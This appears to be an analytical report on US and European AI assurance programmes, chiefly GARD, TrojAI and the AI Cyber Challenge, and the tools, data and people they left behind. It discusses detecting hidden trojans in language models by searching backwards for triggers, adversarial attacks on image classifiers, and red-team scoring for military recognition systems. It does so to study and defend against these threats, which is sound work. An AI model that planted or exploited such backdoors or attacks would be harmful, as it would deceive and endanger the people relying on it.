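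The calculation is still only a rough guide, because it concerns software tasks that a model completes half the time. A power grid operator needs far higher reliability, and progress on software may not help a model describe the grid correctly. GARD shows how much the number of doublings can mislead. Nearly ten doublings at the slower rate fit between its call in February 2019 and the end of fiscal 2024, yet the best ImageNet classifier on RobustBench, from 2024, still misclassifies about 38% of images under attack.

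### Four ways of responding

Five of the programmes finished as planned. XAI, Assured Autonomy and KI-Absicherung were due to end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there was little to decide. DARPA had more choice with GARD, which still had at least a year to run. But in March 2024 DARPA was still giving noise patterns and stickers as examples of GARD's work, and it let the programme close on schedule. It looked for new money instead, and DefenseScoop reports that the White House requested an additional $310 million for DARPA's AI Forward initiative on trustworthy AI in fiscal 2025. The French partners in Confiance.ai also kept to their schedule, although one of them used generative AI to clean up its pictures.

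IARPA added new kinds of model to TrojAI midway. The programme's 2022 extension, which came before language models became the main concern, gave the teams time to study them. Their detectors need access to a model's weights, so although OpenAI announced GPT-3 in June 2020, the teams had to wait for Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. TrojAI's first round on large language models followed 14 months later. An assurance programme that depends on access to weights can therefore fall years behind the leading models even when its managers react quickly.

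DARPA built the AI Cyber Challenge on language models from the start, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers refined the contest from round to round partly because AI was changing fast. The organisers ran internal trials from January to March 2025 and three unscored rounds before the final. Teams could switch to newer models as companies released them, so DARPA did not have to predict in 2023 which model would be best in 2025.

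The teams' choices support ARIA's decision to cancel the £18 million machine-learning award in Safeguarded AI. Two finalists trained open-source models for the contest, but only one used its models in the final. Zhang and colleagues explain that such training is expensive and uncertain and that there is too little data for it, while writing better instructions for a leading commercial model is more predictable. ARIA had reached a similar view about training a specialised model for proofs and world models.

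ARIA could cancel cheaply because it had not yet chosen a winner. DARPA could also have stopped GARD's teams between phases, but it had already paid for most of their work by the time ChatGPT appeared. Finishing was then reasonable, as long as the older kinds of model remained in use.

### What carried over to language models?

Some of GARD's methods are hard to apply to text. Pixel values are numbers, so adversarial training can alter them slightly, within a fixed limit that keeps the picture recognisable. Words have no such scale, and changing a single one can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A free-text answer also has no single correct label to defend. *Position* (2025), which called progress on image robustness slow, argues that the problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate for language models.

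The lesson about testing applies better to language models. A defence that blocks a list of known attacks may fail against somebody who knows how it works, just as image defences did. Testers therefore still need attacks designed for the particular defence.

TrojAI offers more direct evidence because it tested both small classifiers and language models. Weight analysis became much less effective on large models. Reese and colleagues call searching backwards for a trigger arguably the most successful approach as models grew. Purdue's BAIT adapted that search to language models, so the approach remained useful, although the test covered only simple trojans.

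Software can explain a language model's output with a heat map that scores each word of the prompt, much as it scores each area of a picture for an image classifier. Heat maps for text are harder to use because a language model chooses each word of its reply in turn, whereas an image classifier makes one decision about a picture. A 300-word answer could need 300 heat maps. The model can instead explain its answer in plain language, but its explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. XAI's teams had the same problem with explanations they produced after a model had made its decision.

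Some current research resembles the work of XAI's Raytheon BBN team, which matched units inside an image network to concepts. TrojAI's linear probes similarly read a language model's internal activity, but they worked only for known trojans. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement about software security, links to research in which Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into text. The resemblance does not prove that this work grew out of XAI.

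XAI's findings about people may last longer than its software. People checking a language model's advice still need information they do not already have, and a bad explanation can still persuade them. Formal verification has probably carried over least, because the transformers in the 2026 verification contest have about 70,000 parameters each and large language models have billions.

### Can 2026 models outdo the AI Cyber Challenge systems?

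*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by the competition's winner, Team Atlanta, offers a fairly direct comparison for repairing flaws. It tests ten combinations of coding agents and models on the final's 63 planted flaws. The team gave each agent the source code, an input that crashed the program and the crash log. The agent had up to three attempts and received an error message when an attempt failed a check. The team then reviewed all 630 results by hand.

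| | Claude Code with a February 2025 model | Weakest combination, February 2026 | Best combination, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws correctly repaired, out of 63 | 33 | About 36 | About 45 |
| Share of patches that passed automatic checks and were correct | About 62% | About 60% | About 80% |

The table probably understates the improvement. Zhang and colleagues ran the 2025 agent three times and counted a flaw as repaired if any run succeeded, while Team Atlanta ran each 2026 combination once. An agent with a 50% chance of repairing a flaw in one run has an 87.5% chance of repairing it at least once in three independent runs.

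The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software. Two agents running the same model usually differed by only a few patches, and a company's own agent was often no better than a rival's. This suggests that some of the finalists' work on repair agents lost its value as models improved. One of Team Atlanta's ideas from the competition, collecting patches from several agents and having a model choose among them, remained useful. The result was at least as good as the best single agent, and three agents were usually enough.

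Wrong patches are still common. The researchers found 145 that had passed every automatic check. These were wrong most often because they changed the program's normal behaviour or hid a symptom.

Performance at finding flaws is harder to compare, because no public test appears to have run the newest models through the final under the same conditions. Anthropic reports much larger numbers than the competition produced. By 22 May 2026, its Claude Mythos Preview model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, and 1,094 (62.4%) as both real and high or critical severity.

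The AI Cyber Challenge finalists found 18 real vulnerabilities by DARPA's count, but they had six days and far fewer programs to search than Anthropic, which scanned for several months. Anthropic does not give the cost of its scan. It also chose the projects and sells the model, although outside reviewers make its confirmed figures more credible than its raw total.

Other users had mixed results. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of about 30% at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which was using Mythos and two other models. The rate fell as the company supplied more information about its systems. The lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that also appeared in the competition, said Mythos had found one low-severity bug and produced several false positives. Anthropic quotes the security firm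 XBOW calling Mythos a "significant step up", while Axios reports that XBOW found it less powerful at validating exploits.

The main delay now comes after a vulnerability is found. Of the 530 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to developers, 75 had patches by 22 May. Many of the reports were recent, but some developers had also asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, compared with 45 minutes for the competition systems, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The two times aren't directly comparable, because a developer has to check a patch and take responsibility for it. That checking becomes more valuable as vulnerabilities become easier to find, so DARPA's decision to award more points for a patch than for proof of a vulnerability looks better in 2026 than it did in 2023.

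### What did the agencies fund next?

The newer American programmes allow for change in different ways:

| Programme | Call or briefing | Planned length | Kind of AI | Provision for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BENGAL (IARPA) | Nov 2023 | Two years from 2026 | Large language models | Tools must work across models and versions |
| AI Quantified (DARPA) | June 2024 | 36 months from Jan 2025 | Open generative models | Methods must work on more than one model |
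| SABER (DARPA) | March 2025 | 24 months | Recognition systems in drones and ground vehicles | Testers keep adding new attack tools |
| AI Forge (DARPA and the National Science Foundation) | June 2026 | Not announced | Leading AI models | Sponsors revisit the research problems every six months |

DARPA's AI Quantified programme seeks mathematical guarantees about what a model can do. Its web page, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, notes that a model may answer differently when somebody rewords a question. The 2024 solicitation, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, calls for teams to predict some test results from others to within 5%. If a model scores 80% on an unseen set of problems, the prediction should fall between 76% and 84%.

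The solicitation names test models such as Llama, phi-2 and Stable Diffusion, which will be very old by the planned end in early 2028. That matters less if the mathematics holds for other models. DARPA assigned separate teams to develop and test the theory, and Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announces a $3.7 million contract to lead the testing. But each phase lasts 18 months, or about six doublings at METR's faster rate. A theory that works on Llama in the first phase could fail on newer models before the second phase ends.

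SABER tests AI that armed forces might use within one to three years, according to DARPA's *SABER*. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, plans two nine-month exercises, one with a ground vehicle and one with a drone. Each has experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. A team of attackers tries to mislead the machine, and DARPA scores the team by

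R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the machine's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance, and T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, rescaled. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. With equal weights, P at 0.8 and both T and C at 0.5, the score is 1 / 0.6, or 1.67. If a better attack cuts P to 0.5, the score rises to 2.0, which meets the target of a 20% gain by the third experiment. The team would also reach 2.0 by cutting T from 0.5 to 0.2, without reducing the machine's performance any further. Frequent experiments let the team adopt new methods quickly, but a rising score does not always mean the team has found a more serious weakness.

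BENGAL shows how slow procurement can be. IARPA issued the call in November 2023, took proposals until February 2024 and describes the work as a two-year effort beginning in 2026. More than 770 days passed between the call and the start of work, longer than the 640 days ARIA took to change its plan. Over that time, IARPA's *BENGAL* came to list only three of the draft's four topics, omitting the one on bias, although "bias" is still in the programme's name.

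The draft, IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), offers some protection against delay. It excludes methods that work on only one language model or version. It also plans three tests in the first year, after which IARPA can decide whether to fund a second year. However, teams propose their own tests and independent testers check the results, which is a weaker arrangement than TrojAI's use of hidden models.

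AI Forge comes closest to planning for rapid change. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 research problems in interpretability, control and robustness, which the agency chose with AI companies and government users. On explanations, DARPA wants to "move beyond explanations in routine settings toward operational interpretability". It reviews the problems every six months, which is time for about one doubling at METR's slower rate and two at the faster one. These reviews should keep the problems relevant, but university teams may need longer than six months to answer a hard question. If DARPA changes the problems too readily, it could become unable to compare results over time.

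### Can an overtaken programme have been worth funding?

A programme can be useful before something better replaces it. After the final, DARPA offered the AI Cyber Challenge teams a further $1.4 million in prizes for work on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. DARPA paid $830,000, an average of $10,000 per vulnerability. A month later, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. Attackers with a new model could not exploit any of those flaws that developers had already repaired.

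Better models may also improve the competition systems instead of replacing them, because the systems use language models. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching its code with Claude and find little of value. The finalists say their tools are much cheaper, but they have an interest in saying so, and the claim needs to be tested by comparing their tools with Claude on the same programs with the same budget.

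The older technology that GARD studied is still in use. A drone that recognises vehicles from camera images can be vulnerable to a printed pattern, however capable the latest language models are. Bastian writes that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so DARPA still needs research on the kinds of model it was studying in 2019.

Without public funding, some of the AI Cyber Challenge's results might have arrived only a year or two later, because companies that sell coding agents had strong commercial reasons to make them better at repairing software. The case for public funding is stronger for research that customers will not pay for, which is DARPA's reason for AI Forge. Few companies would pay to find out whether somebody else's model contains a hidden trojan, or to publish the cases in which their own detector failed.

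## Which tools, datasets and people outlasted the programmes?

Test data and people have lasted better than finished systems. Researchers outside TrojAI have built on its models, and Team Atlanta was still testing coding agents on the AI Cyber Challenge's planted flaws in 2026. Only two of the seven systems in the challenge's final were still active that year. Most of the evidence about use comes from people who built or funded the products, so it is better evidence of what they released than of how much difference the products made.

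### What the programmes created and what they adopted

| Product | Programme | Origin | Public release | Built or kept by | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | GARD | Adopted | Before GARD | IBM and others | Armory depends on it |
| Armory test bed | GARD | Created | Announced December 2021 | GARD's teams | Tools given to a Pentagon office |
| APRICOT photographs | GARD | Created | In GARD's 2021 collection | GARD's teams | *PAD* tested a defence on them in 2024 |
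| Clean and trojaned models | TrojAI | Created | In rounds, 2020–2024 | NIST | Alan Turing Institute |
| Buttercup | AI Cyber Challenge | Created | August 2025 | Trail of Bits | 1,528 stars on GitHub |
| OSS-CRS | AI Cyber Challenge | Created afterwards | March 2026 | Open Source Security Foundation | 25 vulnerabilities found by its developers |

XAI and Assured Autonomy also left software behind. DARPA planned for XAI to end with a library of modules for building explainable systems, and the company Kitware assembled one, the Explainable AI Toolkit. In Assured Autonomy, Fremont and colleagues used VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, to find failures in Boeing's taxiing system.

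Vanderbilt's verifier NNV was among the tools in the 2026 verification contest, four years after Assured Autonomy was due to end. Entrants have to run on that year's tasks, so this is better evidence that NNV is still maintained than a download page would be, though it does not show that any manufacturer uses it.

Some of the programme's tools were based on earlier work. According to Galois' *Assured Learning*, the company planned to build its monitors with Copilot, a programming language it had created with NASA.

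### How much of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is DARPA's?

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a library of attacks and defences. Developers can use it to attack their own model, add a defence and attack it again. Armory uses ART's attacks to run whole test scenarios. DARPA intended it for people who evaluate systems, including systems they have bought from others.

In its 2021 announcement, DARPA said that ART began outside GARD as a way for academics to share their work, and that GARD was adding datasets and evaluation methods and trying to make the library a "definitive standard". On the Open Source Initiative podcast, GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, named IBM as one of ART's key developers and said that university partners had developed most of the algorithms GARD was providing through the library.

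DARPA therefore cannot take credit for creating ART, but it can take some for improving it. In principle, its share is

credit due to GARD = use of ART today − use it would have had without GARD

To take invented numbers, suppose 1,000 organisations use the library, and 700 of them would have used it if IBM and the universities had continued developing it without GARD. GARD deserves credit for the other 300, although DARPA could truthfully say that all 1,000 use a tool it supported.

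Nobody can observe the 700, but the library's history could help estimate it. Earlier versions show what ART could do before GARD's work began in December 2019, and researchers usually name their funders when they publish a new method. GARD's share is small if most users run only the older attacks and larger if they mainly use methods that GARD's teams added, though IBM might have added some of those methods anyway.

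User counts for different tools also overlap. Everyone who runs Armory's standard attacks uses ART too, so adding the two totals would count those people twice.

Funders can easily claim too much credit. In the same podcast, Draper said that "Moderna started as a spinoff from DARPA", but Moderna's founders set up the vaccine company with venture capital in 2010, and DARPA did not award it a large grant until 2013. The grant may still have mattered a great deal.

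### What the Pentagon's AI office received

According to budget documents, GARD was due to hand over its products to other parts of the Pentagon in fiscal 2024. In March 2024, DefenseScoop quoted Matt Turek as saying that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received "some of those tools and capabilities" and could adapt them to military needs. The Pentagon formed the office in 2022 to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces.

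Turek called the office a natural partner because DARPA works on early-stage research, while the office can share tools across the whole department. He said only that the handover "might enable" wider use of the tools.

His remarks show that DARPA delivered something, but he did not say which tools the office had received, how many people worked with them or whether they had tested any military system. ART and Armory were public before the office existed, so it could have downloaded both without DARPA's help. The handover added something only if it included more than the public code, such as versions adapted to military sensors or help from engineers who knew the software.

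Armed forces have good reasons not to publish weaknesses in their own systems, so the lack of detail is not evidence that the tools went unused. But the office could safely publish how many systems it had tested with the tools and how often a test led to a change.

### Seven open systems that few people could run

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) had a stricter rule about sharing. Teams had to agree to release their code to compete, according to Michael Brown of Trail of Bits on the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). Four teams did so on the day of the results. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said, "We are immediately making these tools available for cyber defenders." AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now links to all seven systems, the challenges and the scoring software.

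Defenders could download the systems, but most would have struggled to run them. Chin, Kim and colleagues examined all seven more than half a year later and found them "largely unusable" outside their original teams (*OSS-CRS*). The teams had designed them for the competition's cloud computers, which the organisers had since shut down. Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage.

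Parts of one system were also hard to reuse in another. A researcher who wanted to combine one team's fuzzer with another team's patching agent would have had to rewrite one of them. Each team had built its own software for routine jobs such as limiting spending on language models, so all seven would have to update their own versions whenever a supplier changed its service.

Four teams made their systems easier to run. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain released standalone versions, and Shellphish published instructions for running its system locally. Trail of Bits spent the month before the results adapting Buttercup to run on a laptop. *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) announced the laptop version on 8 August, the day the company won second prize. Brown says $100 of language-model use is enough for a demonstration in which Buttercup finds and patches a vulnerability.

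Trail of Bits also set aside a significant part of its $3 million prize for maintenance. About a month after the release, it had accepted only tiny changes from outsiders. SourcePulse's *buttercup*, a listing on a website that tracks open-source projects, shows 1,528 GitHub stars for the program. Stars are bookmarks, so they indicate interest but not how many people have run the program.

Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS to make the other systems usable too. A user writes one configuration file that names the systems to run and limits the processors, memory and language-model spending for each. OSS-CRS sets up the systems, compiles the target program and starts the search. It also passes crashes, patches and useful inputs between systems, so one system can try to repair what another has found.

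OSS-CRS accepts any project already prepared for Google's OSS-Fuzz, which covers more than 1,000 projects, so nobody had to prepare each one separately. After moving Atlantis to OSS-CRS, the researchers found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, including three of high severity.

OpenSSF, part of the Linux Foundation, took over hosting OSS-CRS in April 2026. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, describes OpenSSF as a neutral home where contributors can improve the software together. OpenSSF also hosts Fuzzing Brain's system.

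A tool that has a host may still go unmaintained. In a 2026 talk about OSS-CRS, Chin described the finalists' original systems as "largely unmaintained", with two archived by their owners, three showing no activity and two active. The software flaws used in the competition may outlast the systems that searched for them, because Chin's team has included them in CRSBench, a benchmark for testing new systems.

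### From a crash to a repaired program

The organisers also had to deal with the real flaws the systems had found during the final. OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which hired the security company Ada Logics to check each flaw before anyone reported it to a project. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues.

A reproducible crash was not necessarily a security flaw. The developers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect any type of exception, so they do not treat an exception as a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the 27 issues. Some projects had fixed their issues before the reports arrived, probably because the teams had already given those projects new fuzzing harnesses that exposed the same bugs. Woeste does not say how many of the 27 the developers accepted as vulnerabilities.

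The teams then had to learn how to approach developers. Jeff Diecks of OpenSSF said in another episode of its podcast that some projects found it too aggressive for a team to introduce itself with a patch. The teams' working group suggested first opening an issue that explained the bug and how the team had found it, with the patch attached for consideration. The developers of CUPS, a printing system, were grateful for the patches and the extra harnesses.

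DARPA and ARPA-H set aside $1.4 million to encourage real use of the teams' technology. Trail of Bits reported that each team could receive $200,000, which adds up to the full amount across seven teams. According to CyberScoop, teams had to show that their technology was deployed in critical infrastructure, and ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* mentions hospital systems.

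By March 2026, DARPA had paid out 59% of the money. The average of $10,000 per vulnerability looks more like a bounty for finding flaws than a payment for deployment. Repairing a flaw in Linux makes a hospital that runs Linux safer, even if the hospital never installs a cyber reasoning system.

Woeste gives later totals for three teams:

| Team | Vulnerabilities found after the competition | Developers' response |
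|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing Brain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 patched |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, 10 in other software | – |

Developers have therefore fixed at least 45 of these flaws, which benefits anyone who uses the software. In all three cases, however, the people who built the system also ran it. A software project or hospital using one of these systems without its builders' help would be much better evidence that the handover had worked.

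Developers may also need another source of bug reports less than they did when DARPA planned the contest. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Including a tested patch with each report saves developers only some of the work.

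### Where the people went

The clearest example of a career move is from Team Atlanta to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) says several members of its code-security team came from Team Atlanta. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, told Microsoft in an interview that they had considered which company to join after winning. The chance to work on Windows and GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, attracted him.

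Kim now leads the Microsoft group that developed MDASH, a system that uses several AI models to find vulnerabilities. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. DARPA can reasonably claim some influence on this work, but Kim was already a professor at Georgia Tech, and Microsoft might have hired him anyway. In May 2026, MDASH was available only to Microsoft's engineers and a few customers, unlike the systems that DARPA required the teams to release.

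Trail of Bits has applied its experience to other tools. In June 2026, it committed its entire security research organisation to Patch the Planet, an OpenAI scheme to repair open-source software. Its engineers worked with 19 projects in the first week, using OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*, which does not mention Buttercup.

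The evidence about new companies is mostly about intentions. According to OpenSSF's *AIxCC Part 2*, Team Atlanta was working on a commercial service to audit smart contracts, which are programs that run on blockchains. TrojAI's manager, Kristopher Reese, said that some of its teams "might spin off" but that he could not say for certain.

Universities also benefited. Zhang and colleagues class three of the seven finalist teams as academic and Team Atlanta as part academic and part industrial. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* reports that Team Atlanta gave a large part of its winnings to Georgia Tech for further research. Some of this money presumably went towards training students, but to judge its effect we would need to know how many were trained and what they did next.

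Researchers' training also makes it harder to divide the credit between programmes. Brown, who led Buttercup's design, earned his doctorate at Georgia Tech and first worked on a DARPA programme in 2019. Some of the tools he used in his early research came from other government projects, so Buttercup is partly a result of those projects too.

### What 150 publications show

SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* quotes Reese as saying that TrojAI's researchers and testers had produced "a bit more than 150 publications". The number shows that they were busy and shared their work, but it does not measure the quality of their results, since a paper on a detector that later failed counts as much as one on a detector that worked. Researchers can also split one project into several papers.

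Use by outsiders is better evidence. Reese said that Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of TrojAI, had used the programme's data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents trained by reinforcement learning, and had presented the work at a Black Hat security conference. Other researchers can also use the data, because NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* covers the models from every round up to December 2024.

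Georgia Tech reports that Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the AI Cyber Challenge was a runner-up for a distinguished paper award at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It was one of 36 papers recognised out of 3,028 submitted. The reviewers judged the study, not the systems it examined, and much of the study's value lies in explaining why those systems failed.

Agencies could measure their effect on people much better by comparing those they funded with those they nearly funded. In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA could follow members of the teams that finished just above and just below the cut-off for the final. If the two groups were similar beforehand, later differences in their jobs, papers and companies would give a rough estimate of the effect of the finalists' extra money and year of work. One contest has too few teams near the cut-off for a reliable estimate, so DARPA would need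 to combine several programmes. The same method would work for research contracts, because DARPA receives many more proposals than it can fund.

### Are tools and people the real legacy?

There is a good argument for judging GARD by its tools. Draper did not expect to find one perfect defence, so he wanted developers to share a library that would spread new defences quickly as new attacks appeared. On this view, the library matters more than any single accuracy score. DARPA had also promised a test bed from the beginning, so it did not add that goal later to cover up a disappointing result.

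Google contributed a set of failed defences, which DARPA calls "test dummies", to GARD's collection. Each is based on a common idea that does not work, and researchers can practise finding out why.

The objection to counting surviving papers, software and trained people as success is that almost any research programme leaves them, even one whose main idea was wrong. By that standard, almost no programme could fail. These outputs also do little for someone in a car whose detector mistakes a sticker for an object. An agency that mainly wanted a dataset or test bed could have paid for one directly, probably for much less.

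Ambitious goals plausibly improved TrojAI's test data. Its testers kept making harder models because the research teams kept beating the easier ones, and a contractor paid only to produce a dataset might have stopped after the first round. It is less plausible that ambitious goals improved the AI Cyber Challenge's systems, because the pressure to win encouraged teams to build for one temporary cloud, and Chin and colleagues had to solve that problem afterwards.

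TrojAI's models are arguably the clearest legacy in their own right. Few other organisations would have had a reason to train thousands of models for testing and record what was hidden in each. The models would be useful even if every detector in the programme had failed, but for the same reason they cannot make up for the lack of a reliable way to clean a language model.
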